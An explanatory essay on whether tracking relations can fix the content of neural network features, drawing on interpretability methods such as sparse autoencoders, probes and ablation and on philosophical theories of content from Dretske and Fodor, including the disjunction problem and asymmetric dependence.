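# Whether tracking relations can fix the content of neural network features

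## What it means to label a feature

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights over very many examples until the function does a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. People don't write the intermediate steps by hand, so they don't know in advance what those steps compute. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out by studying the parts of trained networks. Much of this work produces labels for those parts. For example, a researcher who finds that a part responds to pictures of dogs might label it "dog". Other parts get labels like "Golden Gate Bridge" or "true statement".

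A label of this kind is a claim about what the part represents, and philosophers of mind have argued for decades about what could make such a claim true. One old and attractive answer is that a state represents whatever it reliably responds to. Interpretability researchers often rely on a similar idea, since many of their tools measure reliable responses. Whether such responses determine what a part of a network represents depends on which part it is, what kind of response it has, and how strong the claim is.

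### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoder features

A network computes with lists of numbers. An image goes in as pixel values, while a language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector. The network's layers then transform these numbers in sequence. The numbers that an input produces at a given layer are the network's activations there. A list of $d$ activations is a point in a $d$-dimensional activation space.

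Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, leave out some rescaling steps and write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

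The attention part (Attn) carries information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where the $W$s and $b$s are weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one entry of the vector $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$, and its activation is that entry's value.

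Early work tried to label neurons one at a time. Many neurons resist this because they are polysemantic: they respond strongly to several things with no evident connection. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that is active for images of cats and for images of cars. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which a network has more things to represent than it has neurons and so spreads them over overlapping combinations of neurons. If that is right, the thing to label is a direction, meaning a vector $v$ in activation space. Its activity on an input with activations $a$ is the dot product $v \cdot a$. (A neuron is the special case in which $v$ picks out a single entry.)

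A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for finding such directions without deciding beforehand what to look for. Researchers train a second, small network to rewrite the activations as

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i(a)\, d_i.$$

The $d_i$ are directions from a large dictionary, sometimes with millions of entries, and training pushes most of the coefficients $f_i(a)$ to zero on any one input. Each direction with its coefficient is one SAE feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) calls the result an approximate decomposition, and the difference between the two sides of the equation matters when someone is trying to find the source of a mistake.

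### Vehicle and content

Researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network and for something in the input. Barez and colleagues (2026) define a feature as "a geometric structure in the model's activation space" whose activity predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes. Researchers who use the word for something internal also differ on what it refers to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and the components of circuits (subnetworks that carry out some task) among the things called features.

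Some individual papers also use "feature" in both senses. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in a 2024 blog post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* In a 2020 paper, Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of internal parts, but they also described neurons that recognise "dog related features", meaning parts of dogs such as heads. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for things like the colour red or a dog snout, but also described features as directions in activation space.

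*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends that interpretability researchers adopt philosophers' standard distinction between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the internal component that does the representing. The content is the external condition (an object, a property, a state of affairs) that it represents. Using "feature" only for the vehicle removes most of the confusion between the two. A label is an interpreter's statement, in words, of a feature's content, and it can be false even when the interpreter knows the feature's direction precisely. Some contents may also have no name in any human language, a possibility Barez and colleagues explicitly allow for. The best available label for such a content is only approximate.

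### How researchers arrive at a label

The simplest way to label a feature is to run the network over a large data set, record how active the feature is on each input, read the inputs that activate it most, and write down what they seem to have in common. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that this method produces plausible labels even for directions chosen at random, and that annotators can label the same direction differently when they use different data sets.

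Large dictionaries contain too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers have automated the procedure. A language model receives the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short explanation of what the feature responds to. Then a model or a person who sees only the explanation predicts how active the feature will be on further inputs. The explanation's score measures how closely the predicted activity matches the actual activity.

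Probing goes in the opposite direction, from a concept to a vehicle. The researcher collects inputs, labels each one for whether the property is present, records the network's activations at a given layer, and trains a small classifier (the probe) to predict the property from those activations. A linear probe computes $w \cdot a + b$, where $a$ is the activation vector, and classifies the property as present when the result is above zero. If the probe does well on inputs held back from its training, the property is decodable at that layer and $w$ is a candidate direction for it. Because the label is chosen first, probing can only find properties that someone has thought to test for.

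The remaining method, unlike the others, intervenes in the network's computation. A researcher can set a feature's activity to zero (ablation), replace it with its value on another input (patching), or increase it (steering), and then see how the output changes. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a famous case in which researchers amplified a component labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" and the network kept mentioning the bridge. Sharkey and colleagues describe a patching experiment with two prompts, one about the capital of France and one about the capital of Italy. Copying activations from the Italy prompt into the France prompt, and checking whether "Paris" changes to "Rome", shows which components matter to the difference between the answers. It can't show which components carry the information that the answer is a city, because both prompts share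 that.

Top inputs, scored explanations and probes measure tracking, which is how a feature's activity varies with what is in the input. Ablation, patching and steering measure effects. The two kinds of result can differ, because a probe can find a property that nothing later in the network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. Interventions can also mislead, because later components can partly compensate for an ablated one, and the measured effect then reflects that compensation as well as the ablated component's role. Even without such compensation, an effect shows only that the component matters, and several accounts of what it does may fit. For example, Sharkey and colleagues note that it may be hard to distinguish a feature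 that recognises deceptive behaviour from a mechanism that causes it.

### Four tracking relations

"Tracks" covers several relations. Let $F$ mean that the feature is active (above some threshold) and $P$ that the property is present in the input. One relation is the probability of the property given activity, $\Pr(P \mid F)$, such as how often there is a dog when the feature is active. Another is the probability of activity given the property, $\Pr(F \mid P)$, or how often the feature is active when there is a dog. Either can be high while the other is low.

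Mutual information combines the two directions in one number. Write $H(P)$ for the entropy of $P$, a measure in bits of how uncertain one is about whether the property is present. Then

$$I(P;F) = H(P) - H(P \mid F)$$

is the amount by which learning the feature's state reduces that uncertainty on average. It is zero when the two are statistically independent. It takes no notice of sign, so a feature that went silent exactly when a dog appeared would score as well as one that lit up.

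*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that is active only on pets, and a test set of two dogs, one cat and three animals that are not pets. If we add six pictures with no animals, making twelve in all, the candidate labels get the scores below. The first two columns match the original example, and the last is calculated for the set of twelve.

| Candidate label | Property given activity | Activity given property | Mutual information (bits) |
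|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The first column doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second doesn't distinguish between "dog", "cat" and "pet". Mutual information is highest for "pet". But if we remove the three non-pets from the test set, "pet" and "animal" apply to exactly the same pictures and get the same score in every column, even though the neuron hasn't changed.

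The remaining relation is causal dependence. A feature's activity depends on a property if changing whether the property is present, with the rest of the input held fixed, would change the activity. This requires more than a statistical association. Pohl, Walker and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* with an experimenter who is looking for a brain response that represents the ripeness of apples. The experimenter uses a variety in which red apples tend to be ripe and green ones unripe, so a response to colour will carry information about ripeness and look like a representation of it. Testing a variety that can be ripe while green exposes the mistake, because among apples of one colour the response carries no information about ripeness.

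Pohl and colleagues organise the evidence for representation under four headings, which interpretability researchers can also use. Let $r$ be a response, $s$ a property of interest and $n$ other properties. Sensitivity is $I(s;r)/H(s)$, the share of the uncertainty about the property that the response removes. Specificity is $I(s;r)/H(r)$, the share of the variation in the response that goes with the property. Medical tests use the same two words for different quantities. Invariance is $1 - I(n;r \mid s)/H(r \mid s)$, which is high when the other properties account for little of the variation in the response that remains once the property of interest is fixed. Functionality means that later processes use the information. Showing this requires causal evidence, ideally from interfering with the response directly, as when stimulating neurons tuned to one direction of motion shifted the direction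 that an animal reported seeing.

Conditional sensitivity, $I(s;r \mid n)/H(s \mid n)$, can reveal that a response tracks colour rather than ripeness. It measures how much information the response $r$ gives about ripeness $s$ once colour $n$ is known, as a fraction of the uncertainty that remains. If colour completely determines ripeness in the available apples, the numerator and denominator are both zero and the ratio is undefined. The check therefore requires some apples of the same colour that differ in ripeness.

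### Why a label claims more than a correlation

Suppose a feature is active on 95 per cent of the dog photographs in some collection and also on a handful of photographs of foxes at dusk. These correlations alone don't make any of the feature's activity an error. Labelling the feature "dog" adds a standard of correctness. If the feature's content is dogs, then the network misrepresents the foxes when the feature is active on them. A rival interpreter could label the feature "dog or fox at dusk", and the same activity would no longer count as an error. The disjunction problem, as philosophers call it, is to explain why that label would be wrong.

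A state can be wrong often without losing its content. Pohl and colleagues mention people who are bad at telling trees apart and represent many trees as beeches when they are not. The sensitivity of their state to tree species is well below one, but the state may still be about species.

A label also implies predictions about inputs outside the collection. Someone who accepts "dog" will expect activity on a breed that the collection omitted, and someone who accepts "furry animal on a lead" will expect it on a ferret on a lead, though both labels may fit the collection equally well. The feature's content determines when its activity would be correct, but we can use that content to predict its activity only if we assume the network is roughly as competent on the new inputs as on the old ones. Sharkey and colleagues urge researchers to treat labels as hypotheses and to test whether they predict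 the network's behaviour. This is good advice, but a single failed prediction does not show whether the label was wrong or the label was right and the network made an error.

### The network's errors and the instrument's

When a "coffee" feature activates on coffins, as in the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, there are three possible explanations. The first is that the network has mistaken coffins for coffee and its later layers process the text accordingly. Only in this case does the network misrepresent anything. The second is that the feature's content was never coffee, and a better label would mention the letters that the two words share. The third, which can also arise with probes, is that the SAE is wrong and the network is not. The SAE is a separately trained network with its own faults, and its encoder may produce a large "coffee" coefficient where the original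 network holds nothing that its later layers would treat as coffee.

SAEs can introduce large errors. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features, the model's performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. In the much smaller GPT-2, a similar replacement reduced performance by 10 per cent with SAEs trained on data for one task and by 40 per cent with SAEs trained on the full range of text. Much of the reconstruction error can be predicted from the original activations, which suggests that SAEs systematically miss some of what the activations contain. The features an SAE finds also depend on its training data. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had one.

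A probe raises the same issue in a simpler form. If it classifies a false statement as true, the probe has made a mistake, but the network may not have. To attribute an error to the network, a researcher needs evidence that the network itself treats the input in the mistaken way, for example that its unmodified output on the coffin text shifts towards coffee.

### What fixes the content

Sharkey and colleagues count the lack of clarity about what features are among the most significant open questions in interpretability, though they add that confused concepts can still be useful in practice. The definition in Barez and colleagues requires both tracking and effects, which improves on requiring either alone. But it does not obviously settle which of two concepts a feature represents when the two always occur together, since whatever predicts one predicts the other, and a behaviour that goes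 with one may go with the other too. Barez and colleagues also caution that finding a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests does not show that the model represents refusal only in that way. Hu and colleagues note that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity, so the choice of vehicle is itself a hypothesis.

Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation about cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things. They cite a 2023 paper in which Harding turned criteria from philosophical theories of content into tests that researchers can run. Harding argued that one established technique for erasing a concept from activations cannot distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from a confounding one. Williams and colleagues list four relations that might, alone or in combination, determine the content of a vector inside a trained network: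 its relations to inputs from the environment, to the behaviour it helps to produce, to the examples the network trained on, and to the network's other representations.

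## Why tracking has trouble with error and with coextensive properties

If only a feature's relation to its inputs fixes its content, the simplest theory is that a state means whatever reliably causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the crude causal theory, according to *Covariance II*. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, formulates it as the claim that events of type S express the property P if it is a law that Ps cause S-events. Both philosophers were writing about mental symbols, but the theory can also be applied to features. A feature then means dog if dogs in the input reliably activate it, which is roughly what a researcher assumes when labelling a feature from the inputs that activate it most strongly.

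The theory improves on the older idea that representations resemble what they represent. Resemblance is symmetric, but a portrait represents its sitter without the sitter representing the portrait. Resemblance also can't determine which of several lookalikes is represented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both twins, but it is a photograph of Judy because she played the right part in producing it.

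Philosophers who defend causal theories usually also want to explain what makes a state mean something without using words such as "means", "true" or "intends", since otherwise the explanation would be circular. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, treats this as the minimum that a theory of representation has to achieve. They therefore can't account for error by saying that a feature means dog because it is active on dogs "apart from mistakes", since which activations count as mistakes depends on what the feature means.

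### Information cannot be false

Fred Dretske gave the idea a precise form in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Cohen, in *Information and Content*, sets out the definition. A signal $r$ carries the information that $p$, for a receiver who already knows $k$, just in case

$$\Pr(p \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(p \mid k) < 1.$$

For Dretske, a signal carries the information that $p$ only if it makes $p$ certain and $p was not certain already. He also required the connection to support counterfactuals. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the temperature next door, even if the two rooms happen to be equally warm, because its reading would not change if the other room alone got colder.

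A signal that meets these conditions usually carries several pieces of information at once. If a feature's activity guarantees a poodle, it also guarantees a dog and an animal. Dretske called one piece of information nested in another when the second carries the first. He took a signal's content to be the information that is not nested in any other information it carries. Here that is "poodle", because "dog" and "animal" are both nested in it.

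Information in this sense can't be false. If $p$ has probability 1 given the signal, the signal doesn't occur without $p$, so no occurrence of it can be a mistake about $p$. Fodor observes that correlations can be more or less reliable, but nothing counts as a miscorrelation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a patient's spots, which guarantee that she has measles given the right background, with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles", which someone can utter when she is well. Anyone who labels a feature "dog" and talks about its errors treats it more like the sentence than the spots.

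On Dretske's definition, the feature that is active on most dog photographs and on a few foxes at dusk carries at most the information that there is either a dog or a fox at dusk. We could require only a high probability instead, but Roche and Sober point out in *Disjunction and Distality* that any threshold below 1 is arbitrary (why 0.95 and not 0.949?). Dretske allowed for error by letting only the correlations in an initial learning period fix the content, but Fodor argued that the same problem arises within that period.

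### The disjunction problem

Horses might reliably cause a certain mental symbol in someone, and a distant cow on a dark night might cause it too. We would naturally say that the person mistook the cow for a horse. But the crude causal theory gives us no reason to treat the cow differently from the horses, since cows on dark nights also cause the symbol. On that theory, the symbol means "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person's thought was true.

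Fodor put the argument in general terms in 1984. Suppose situations of type S cause most tokens (individual occurrences) of a symbol R, and we want to say that R represents S. We would like to count the occasional "wild" tokens that occur without an S as errors, but they too have a cause, T. If R represents whatever its tokens correlate with, the best candidate is "S or T", because R correlates better with the disjunction than with either S or T alone. But if R means "S or T", the tokens that T caused are true.

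Some numbers make it clear how general this is. Let the symbol occur 100 times, 90 times because of a horse and 10 times because of a cow in the dark. The probability of a horse given the symbol is 0.9, while the probability of a horse or a cow in the dark is 1. For any two properties that exclude each other,

$$\Pr(A \text{ or } B \mid F) = \Pr(A \mid F) + \Pr(B \mid F),$$

so adding another cause to the label always raises this score. An interpreter who chooses the label with the highest score will never find an error, because every apparent error is a reason to widen the label.

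Causes that never occurred can help fix a concept's content. Fodor cites Dretske's example of a planet that has both water (H₂O) and XYZ, an imaginary substance that people there can't tell from water. Someone there learns the word "water" only from samples of XYZ. Dretske concluded that this person's concept covers both liquids, because H₂O would have caused the person to use the concept if it had turned up. By the same reasoning, the content of a feature in a neural network would depend partly on inputs that the feature never received.

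Banning disjunctive contents would be too quick. In a passage from *Psychosemantics* (1987) that Roche and Sober quote, Fodor says that a causal theory has to distinguish two kinds of case in which A and B both cause a symbol. In one, the symbol means "A or B". In the other, it means A, and the tokens that B causes misrepresent. Grammar won't help to distinguish them, because the best label for a neuron that is active on dogs and cats might be the single word "pet", but an interpreter could also write it as "dog or cat".

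A thought can also have unwanted causes when nobody has made a mistake. In Boghossian's example, a thought about platypuses prompts a thought about cows, and the crude theory implies that the second thought is about cows or platypus-thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which may bring dogs to mind when no dog is present. A language model's "dog" feature could well be active on that question, and few interpreters would want to relabel the feature "dog or question about Fido".

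### What probabilities alone can do

An alternative measure, the probability of the symbol given what a label describes, favours "horse" over "horse or cow in the dark", but it also favours labels that are too narrow. Suppose the 90 horses that triggered the symbol were among 100 that the person met, and the 10 cows were among 200 that the person met in the dark. The symbol's probability is then 0.9 given a horse, 0.05 given a cow in the dark, and 100/300, or about 0.33, given either. But if the 90 horses were exactly the ones in daylight, "horse in daylight" scores 1 and beats "horse".

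Roche and Sober examined such measures systematically. They define a purely probabilistic causal theory as one that chooses a state's content from the state's possible causes using only probabilities. They state eight such theories, two of which are equivalent. Some require the property to be certain given the state, or the state to be certain given the property. Others require the property or the state to raise the probability of the other. Others require the property to score higher than its rivals, either on a conditional probability or on how much one raises the other's probability. Roche and Sober get another 240 theories by joining these with "and" or "or".

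Roche and Sober test each theory against the disjunction problem and the distality problem. The distality problem arises because causes come in chains. A dog produces a pattern on the retina, which produces a state in the brain, and a theory should be able to give that state the content "dog" instead of "retinal pattern". Roche and Sober set a low bar, since a theory passes a test if it gives the right content on at least one possible assignment of probabilities that fits the problem.

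None of the theories passes both tests. The theory that picks the property with the highest probability given the state can handle distality, because dogs produce many different retinal patterns and "dog" can be more probable than any one of them. It fails on disjunctions for the reason we have seen. The theory that requires the property to be certain given the state fails both tests. All the other basic theories pass on disjunctions and fail on distality. We can see why by taking the measure that favoured "horse". Let $D$ be the presence of a dog, $E$ the retinal pattern and $F$ the state, and suppose that the dog affects the state only through the pattern. Then

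$$\Pr(F \mid D) = \Pr(F \mid E)\Pr(E \mid D) + \Pr(F \mid \neg E)\Pr(\neg E \mid D).$$

The right-hand side is an average of the state's probability with the pattern and its probability without it. Whenever the pattern makes the state more likely and dogs sometimes fail to produce the pattern, this average is below $\Pr(F \mid E)$, so the state is more likely given the pattern than given a dog.

In a network, the causal chain runs from the dog through the pixels and earlier layers to the feature, and the activations one layer back will generally predict the feature's activity better than dogs do. Mutual information with the feature has the same problem, since it can't be greater for an earlier link than for a later one. Researchers rarely run into this because they decide beforehand that labels will name properties of the image or text, which is a sensible choice but not one the statistics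 determine.

Roche and Sober take no stand on whether content is purely probabilistic. Their result is compatible with theories that combine probabilities with something else, and the oldest proposed addition is a restriction to favourable circumstances.

### Normal conditions

One could say that a state means whatever causes it under normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance, and count what happens in other conditions as error. If cows cause the horse symbol only in the dark, those cases would be errors. Boghossian, following Fodor, sees this strategy behind most causal theories. Their defenders look for a situation in which only the thing a symbol refers to can cause it.

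A theory that appeals to normal conditions has to specify them without mentioning the content. Cohen shows why this is hard with the example of a microscope, which is a bad way to find out whether there is an aardvark in the room but a good way to find out whether there is a paramecium. Which conditions are normal therefore depends on what the belief is about, which is what the conditions were meant to explain. The same difficulty arises for networks. Black-and-white photographs are good inputs for a feature that represents a shape but useless for one that represents a colour, so an interpreter can't decide whether they are normal without a view on which kind of content the feature has.

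Fodor argues that it seems easy to say what an instrument represents only because we know what the instrument is for. The length of a thermometer's column varies with the air temperature, provided there is a vacuum in the tube. We count a reading from a leaky tube as an error because people build thermometers to measure air temperature. A coin in someone's pocket has no such purpose. Its diameter varies with the air temperature if the person's body temperature is held fixed, and with body temperature if the air temperature is held fixed. Nothing makes one of these temperatures what the diameter represents and the other a background condition.

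Even an agreed list of normal conditions would leave a gap in the argument. Suppose that a tree's rings represent its age in normal growing conditions, and that boring insects then make marks that look exactly like rings. Fodor allows that the marks might count as rings and asks what they represent. From "in normal conditions, rings represent age" nothing follows about rings that formed in abnormal conditions. They might represent the tree's age wrongly, or they might represent the work of the insects correctly. To choose the first answer we need a reason to think that normal and abnormal rings have the same content, and this was the disjunction problem all along. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a further option, which is that the state means not "dog" but "dog in normal conditions".)

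For a trained network, the obvious candidate for normal conditions is the training distribution, which we can specify without mentioning any feature's content. But it gives odd results. If foxes at dusk were in the training data and activated the feature there, they become part of its content, however badly the network did on them. If they were absent, the feature's response to them now counts as an error, although the network works in exactly the same way in both cases. And facts about which inputs activate a feature during training still don't by themselves determine what its activity means on other inputs.

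Fodor concluded in 1984 that the distinction between normal and wild tokens depends on purpose. Abnormal rings would have the same content as normal ones if both had the same job. He thought a causal theorist could appeal to natural purposes, as long as those purposes didn't depend on anyone's intentions. Such a theory implies that misrepresentation never occurs when everything is normal, a drawback he was willing to accept.

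### States that are wrong every time

In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) objects to how tracking theories handle states that go wrong in the same way all the time. Philosophers who discuss the disjunction problem mostly have occasional mistakes in mind, such as taking a cow for a horse on a dark night. A state reliably misrepresents a property P when it represents objects as having P, most or all of those objects lack P, and it would misrepresent them again in the same circumstances.

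Colour is her main example. Some philosophers hold that objects have no colours of the kind our experience presents, only surfaces that reflect light in various ways. If they are right, someone who sees a tomato as red is wrong about it, and wrong in the same way each time. The experience of red still tracks a kind of surface reflectance, which makes it useful. A driver can find a red car in a car park by looking for red, whether or not the car really has that colour. Sweetness and bitterness could work similarly. Tasting sugars and poisons differently helps an animal even if neither taste corresponds to a property of the food.

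This usefulness creates the problem. On one kind of tracking theory, a state's content is whatever it responds to in the conditions where it helps its owner survive or flourish. But a colour experience that is reliably wrong can help its owner in those conditions, so the theory implies that it correctly represents reflectance. Theories based on the conditions in which a state helped our ancestors don't do much better. They allow for reliable error if our ancestors lived among coloured objects and the colours have since vanished, but nobody believes that. Mendelovici thinks Fodor's later theory of asymmetric dependence, on which a state's other causes depend on the one it represents and not the reverse, has the same trouble with states whose strongest causal connection is to something they don't represent. In her view, all these theories allow misrepresentation only where something else has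 also gone wrong, such as poor conditions, a change of environment or a weak causal link.

One can deny that colour experience is mistaken and say that it represents reflectances. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a theory of content then settles whether colours exist, and that looks like the wrong sort of reason to believe in them. The encyclopedia also describes an example that is better than colour because of the inference that goes with it.

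Suppose someone represents certain objects as intrinsically heavy, as if weight depended only on the object. No object has that property, yet the same objects cause this representation every time. The person may infer that these objects would be just as hard to lift on the Moon. To explain that mistaken inference, we need to give the representation a content that nothing satisfies.

Mendelovici claims only that reliable misrepresentation is possible. Artiga replies in *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics* that theories of content as function can accommodate most cases, and that the rest are no objection. Mendelovici (2016) defends the original argument against him in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, and the dispute is still open.

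Suppose that annotators labeled every husky "wolf" in a training set that contained no wolves, and that the trained network has a feature that is active on all huskies and leads to the output "wolf". By any tracking measure, it is an excellent husky feature. Anyone who claims that it misrepresents huskies as wolves has to appeal to something other than tracking, such as the meaning of the output word.

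### Coextension without error

Coextensive properties cause trouble even when a state never occurs without its supposed content. If P and Q belong to exactly the same things, a feature that is active on all of those things and nothing else fits both "P" and "Q" perfectly. There are no errors to explain, and improving the network's accuracy would not settle which property the feature represents.

The problem is more serious the more firmly the two properties go together. In the weakest case, they coincide only in some data set. For example, every dog in a collection of photographs might be on a lead, although many dogs elsewhere are not. If the network was trained on that collection, the properties are coextensive only in training. An experimenter can separate them by finding a photograph of a dog without a lead, or by editing the lead out of an existing one.

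Other properties coincide throughout the actual world, but by accident. In the standard philosophical example, every creature with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa. An experimenter can still separate the two properties by giving a language model a paragraph about an invented creature with a heart and no kidneys. An image classifier is harder to test this way, since ordinary photographs show neither organ.

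A law of nature may also keep two properties together. An object's inertial mass is its resistance to acceleration, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. As far as physicists can measure, the two always match. An experimenter can't record a real exception but can simulate one and show the network a video of it, or describe one in words. If the feature's content concerns real objects, testing the network's response to a depicted exception may not be quite the same as testing its response to a real one.

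Finally, some properties necessarily occur together. A closed figure with straight sides is triangular (it has three angles) if and only if it is trilateral (it has three sides), so no possible input has one property without the other. Showing the network three lines that don't meet could reveal whether it relies on corners or edges, but it wouldn't separate the two properties, because that figure is neither triangular nor trilateral. Quine's pair, rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, is another example.

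Dretske's demand for counterfactual support handles some accidental coextensions, as it did with the thermometer and the room next door, but it fails for lawful and necessary ones. Cohen points out that in those cases Dretske's definition excludes both facts as content, rather than merely failing to choose between them. If each fact guarantees the other, each is nested in the other, and the definition excludes any content nested in something else the signal carries. Adding favourable conditions doesn't help when the same conditions are best for both properties. Where the coextension is necessary, a state that covaries with one property will covary with the other in every possible condition.

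### Four units with the same training record

The case that matters most for interpretability is coextension confined to training, and a very small example shows what it leaves open. Let $p$ be 1 when property P is present in the input and 0 when it is absent, and let $q$ do the same for Q. A unit fires when

$$w_p\,p + w_q\,q \ge 0.5.$$

In training, $p$ and $q$ are always both 1 or both 0. Here are four choices of weights and what each unit does on every possible input.

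| Weights $(w_p, w_q)$ | Both | Neither | P only | Q only | The unit detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | fires | silent | fires | silent | P |
| (0.1, 0.9) | fires | silent | silent | fires | Q |
| (0.4, 0.4) | fires | silent | silent | silent | P and Q |
| (0.6, 0.6) | fires | silent | fires | fires | P or Q |

The training data contains only the "both" and "neither" columns, where the four units behave identically. Every statistical measure of tracking therefore gives all four labels the same score.

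In training, $p = q$, so the weighted sum is $(w_p + w_q)\,p$. Only the sum of the weights affects what the unit does there, and any sum of at least 0.5 gives the same behaviour. When P occurs without Q, the unit fires if $w_p \ge 0.5$, and when Q occurs without P, it fires if $w_q \ge 0.5$.

Training can't correct for this. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. (This requires replacing the sharp threshold with a smooth function.) Since $p$ and $q$ are equal on every example, both weights receive the same adjustment at every step, and the difference between them never changes. Weights that start at (0.3, −0.5) and each rise by 0.6 end at (0.9, 0.1), and the unit detects P. If the starting values are swapped, it detects Q. Researchers usually set starting weights at random, so in this example chance decides what the unit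 detects. Real networks are more complicated, because P and Q aren't supplied as two separate numbers and one may be much easier to compute than the other.

### The argument, premise by premise

We can now state the case against tracking as an argument.

1. What a feature's activity tracks within training fixes its content.
2. Within training, P and Q coincide.
3. So tracking within training does not favour P over Q.
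4. Yet the labels "P" and "Q" predict different behaviour from an equally competent network on inputs where the properties come apart, so they are not two names for one content.
5. So nothing that fixes the feature's content makes "P" the right label rather than "Q".

Defenders of several theories of content reject premise 1, for different reasons. Those who use probabilities over a wider range of inputs deny that only training inputs count. Fodor, in his later theory, appeals instead to laws and how they depend on one another. Those who think that function fixes content say that what matters is which effect explains why training kept the feature. Those who look to consumers or to a network's internal structure think that tracking is at most part of what fixes content. Those who take tracking to be causal dependence accept premises 1 and 2 but reject the step to 3. Those who think that content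 can be indeterminate accept the whole argument and deny that one of the labels has to be right.

The step from 2 to 3 is sound if tracking is a matter of frequencies, because no frequency can distinguish P from Q when they occur on exactly the same training inputs. The step isn't sound if tracking is causal dependence, because an intervention can distinguish them. If we remove Q from a training input that has both properties, a unit with weights (0.9, 0.1) on P and Q still fires. If we remove P instead, it stops firing. So its firing on that input depends on P and not on Q, whether or not anyone intervenes.

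Interventions of this kind distinguish all four units in the table, which no amount of training data can do. But they don't solve the disjunction problem. When we remove either property from an input that has both, the unit with weights (0.6, 0.6) still fires. One interpreter may label it "P or Q" and find no errors, while another may label it "P" and say that it misrepresents inputs that have only Q. The two agree on the result of every intervention, so no further experiment on what makes the unit fire will settle who is right.

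## Fodor's asymmetric dependence applied to a trained network

Fodor's later theory of content offers a way to decide whether the unit with weights (0.6, 0.6) means "P or Q", or means "P" and is sometimes wrong. Its criterion is how the links between the unit and its causes depend on one another, such as whether Qs would still activate the unit if Ps stopped activating it.

### The conditions

Fodor published the theory in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and gave its fullest version in *A Theory of Content* (1990). He was writing about symbols in a language of thought, an inner code in which he believed people think. Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, lists the 1990 conditions. With a feature $F$ in place of the symbol, $F$ has the content P if:

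1. It is a law that Ps activate $F$.
2. Some Ps have actually activated $F$.
3. If anything else actually activates $F$, its doing so depends asymmetrically on Ps doing so.
4. Some things that are not Ps have actually activated $F$.

These laws are looser than the laws of physics. In *A Theory of Reference*, Hilary Putnam compares them to a geologist's claim that, other things being equal, one kind of rock lies below another. So if a dog in a dark room fails to activate a feature, that doesn't violate the law that dogs activate it.

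Cohen spells out asymmetric dependence with two conditionals. Let $L_P$ be the law that Ps activate $F$ and $L_Q$ the law that Qs do. Then $L_Q$ depends asymmetrically on $L_P$ just in case

- if $L_P$ did not hold, $L_Q$ would not hold either, and
- if $L_Q$ did not hold, $L_P$ would still hold.

*Fodor*, a page of Lancaster University course notes, illustrates asymmetric dependence with naming and paging. People can have names without anyone paging them, but nobody can page a person who has no name.

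"Breaking" a law means supposing that it doesn't hold and asking what else would change. When a person mistakes a cow for a horse on a dark night, the cow causes the horse symbol only because it looks like a horse and horses cause that symbol. If we break the law that horses cause the symbol, cows in the dark stop causing it too. But the person could learn to tell cows from horses at night, and then cows would stop causing the symbol while horses went on causing it. The law connecting cows to the symbol depends on the law connecting horses to it, but not the reverse, so the symbol means "horse" and the person made a mistake.

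The same reasoning applies to the question about Fido, which makes someone think of dogs only because dogs themselves can. This explanation doesn't require calling the question abnormal or the thought an error, which Fodor considered an advantage over theories that appeal to normal conditions.

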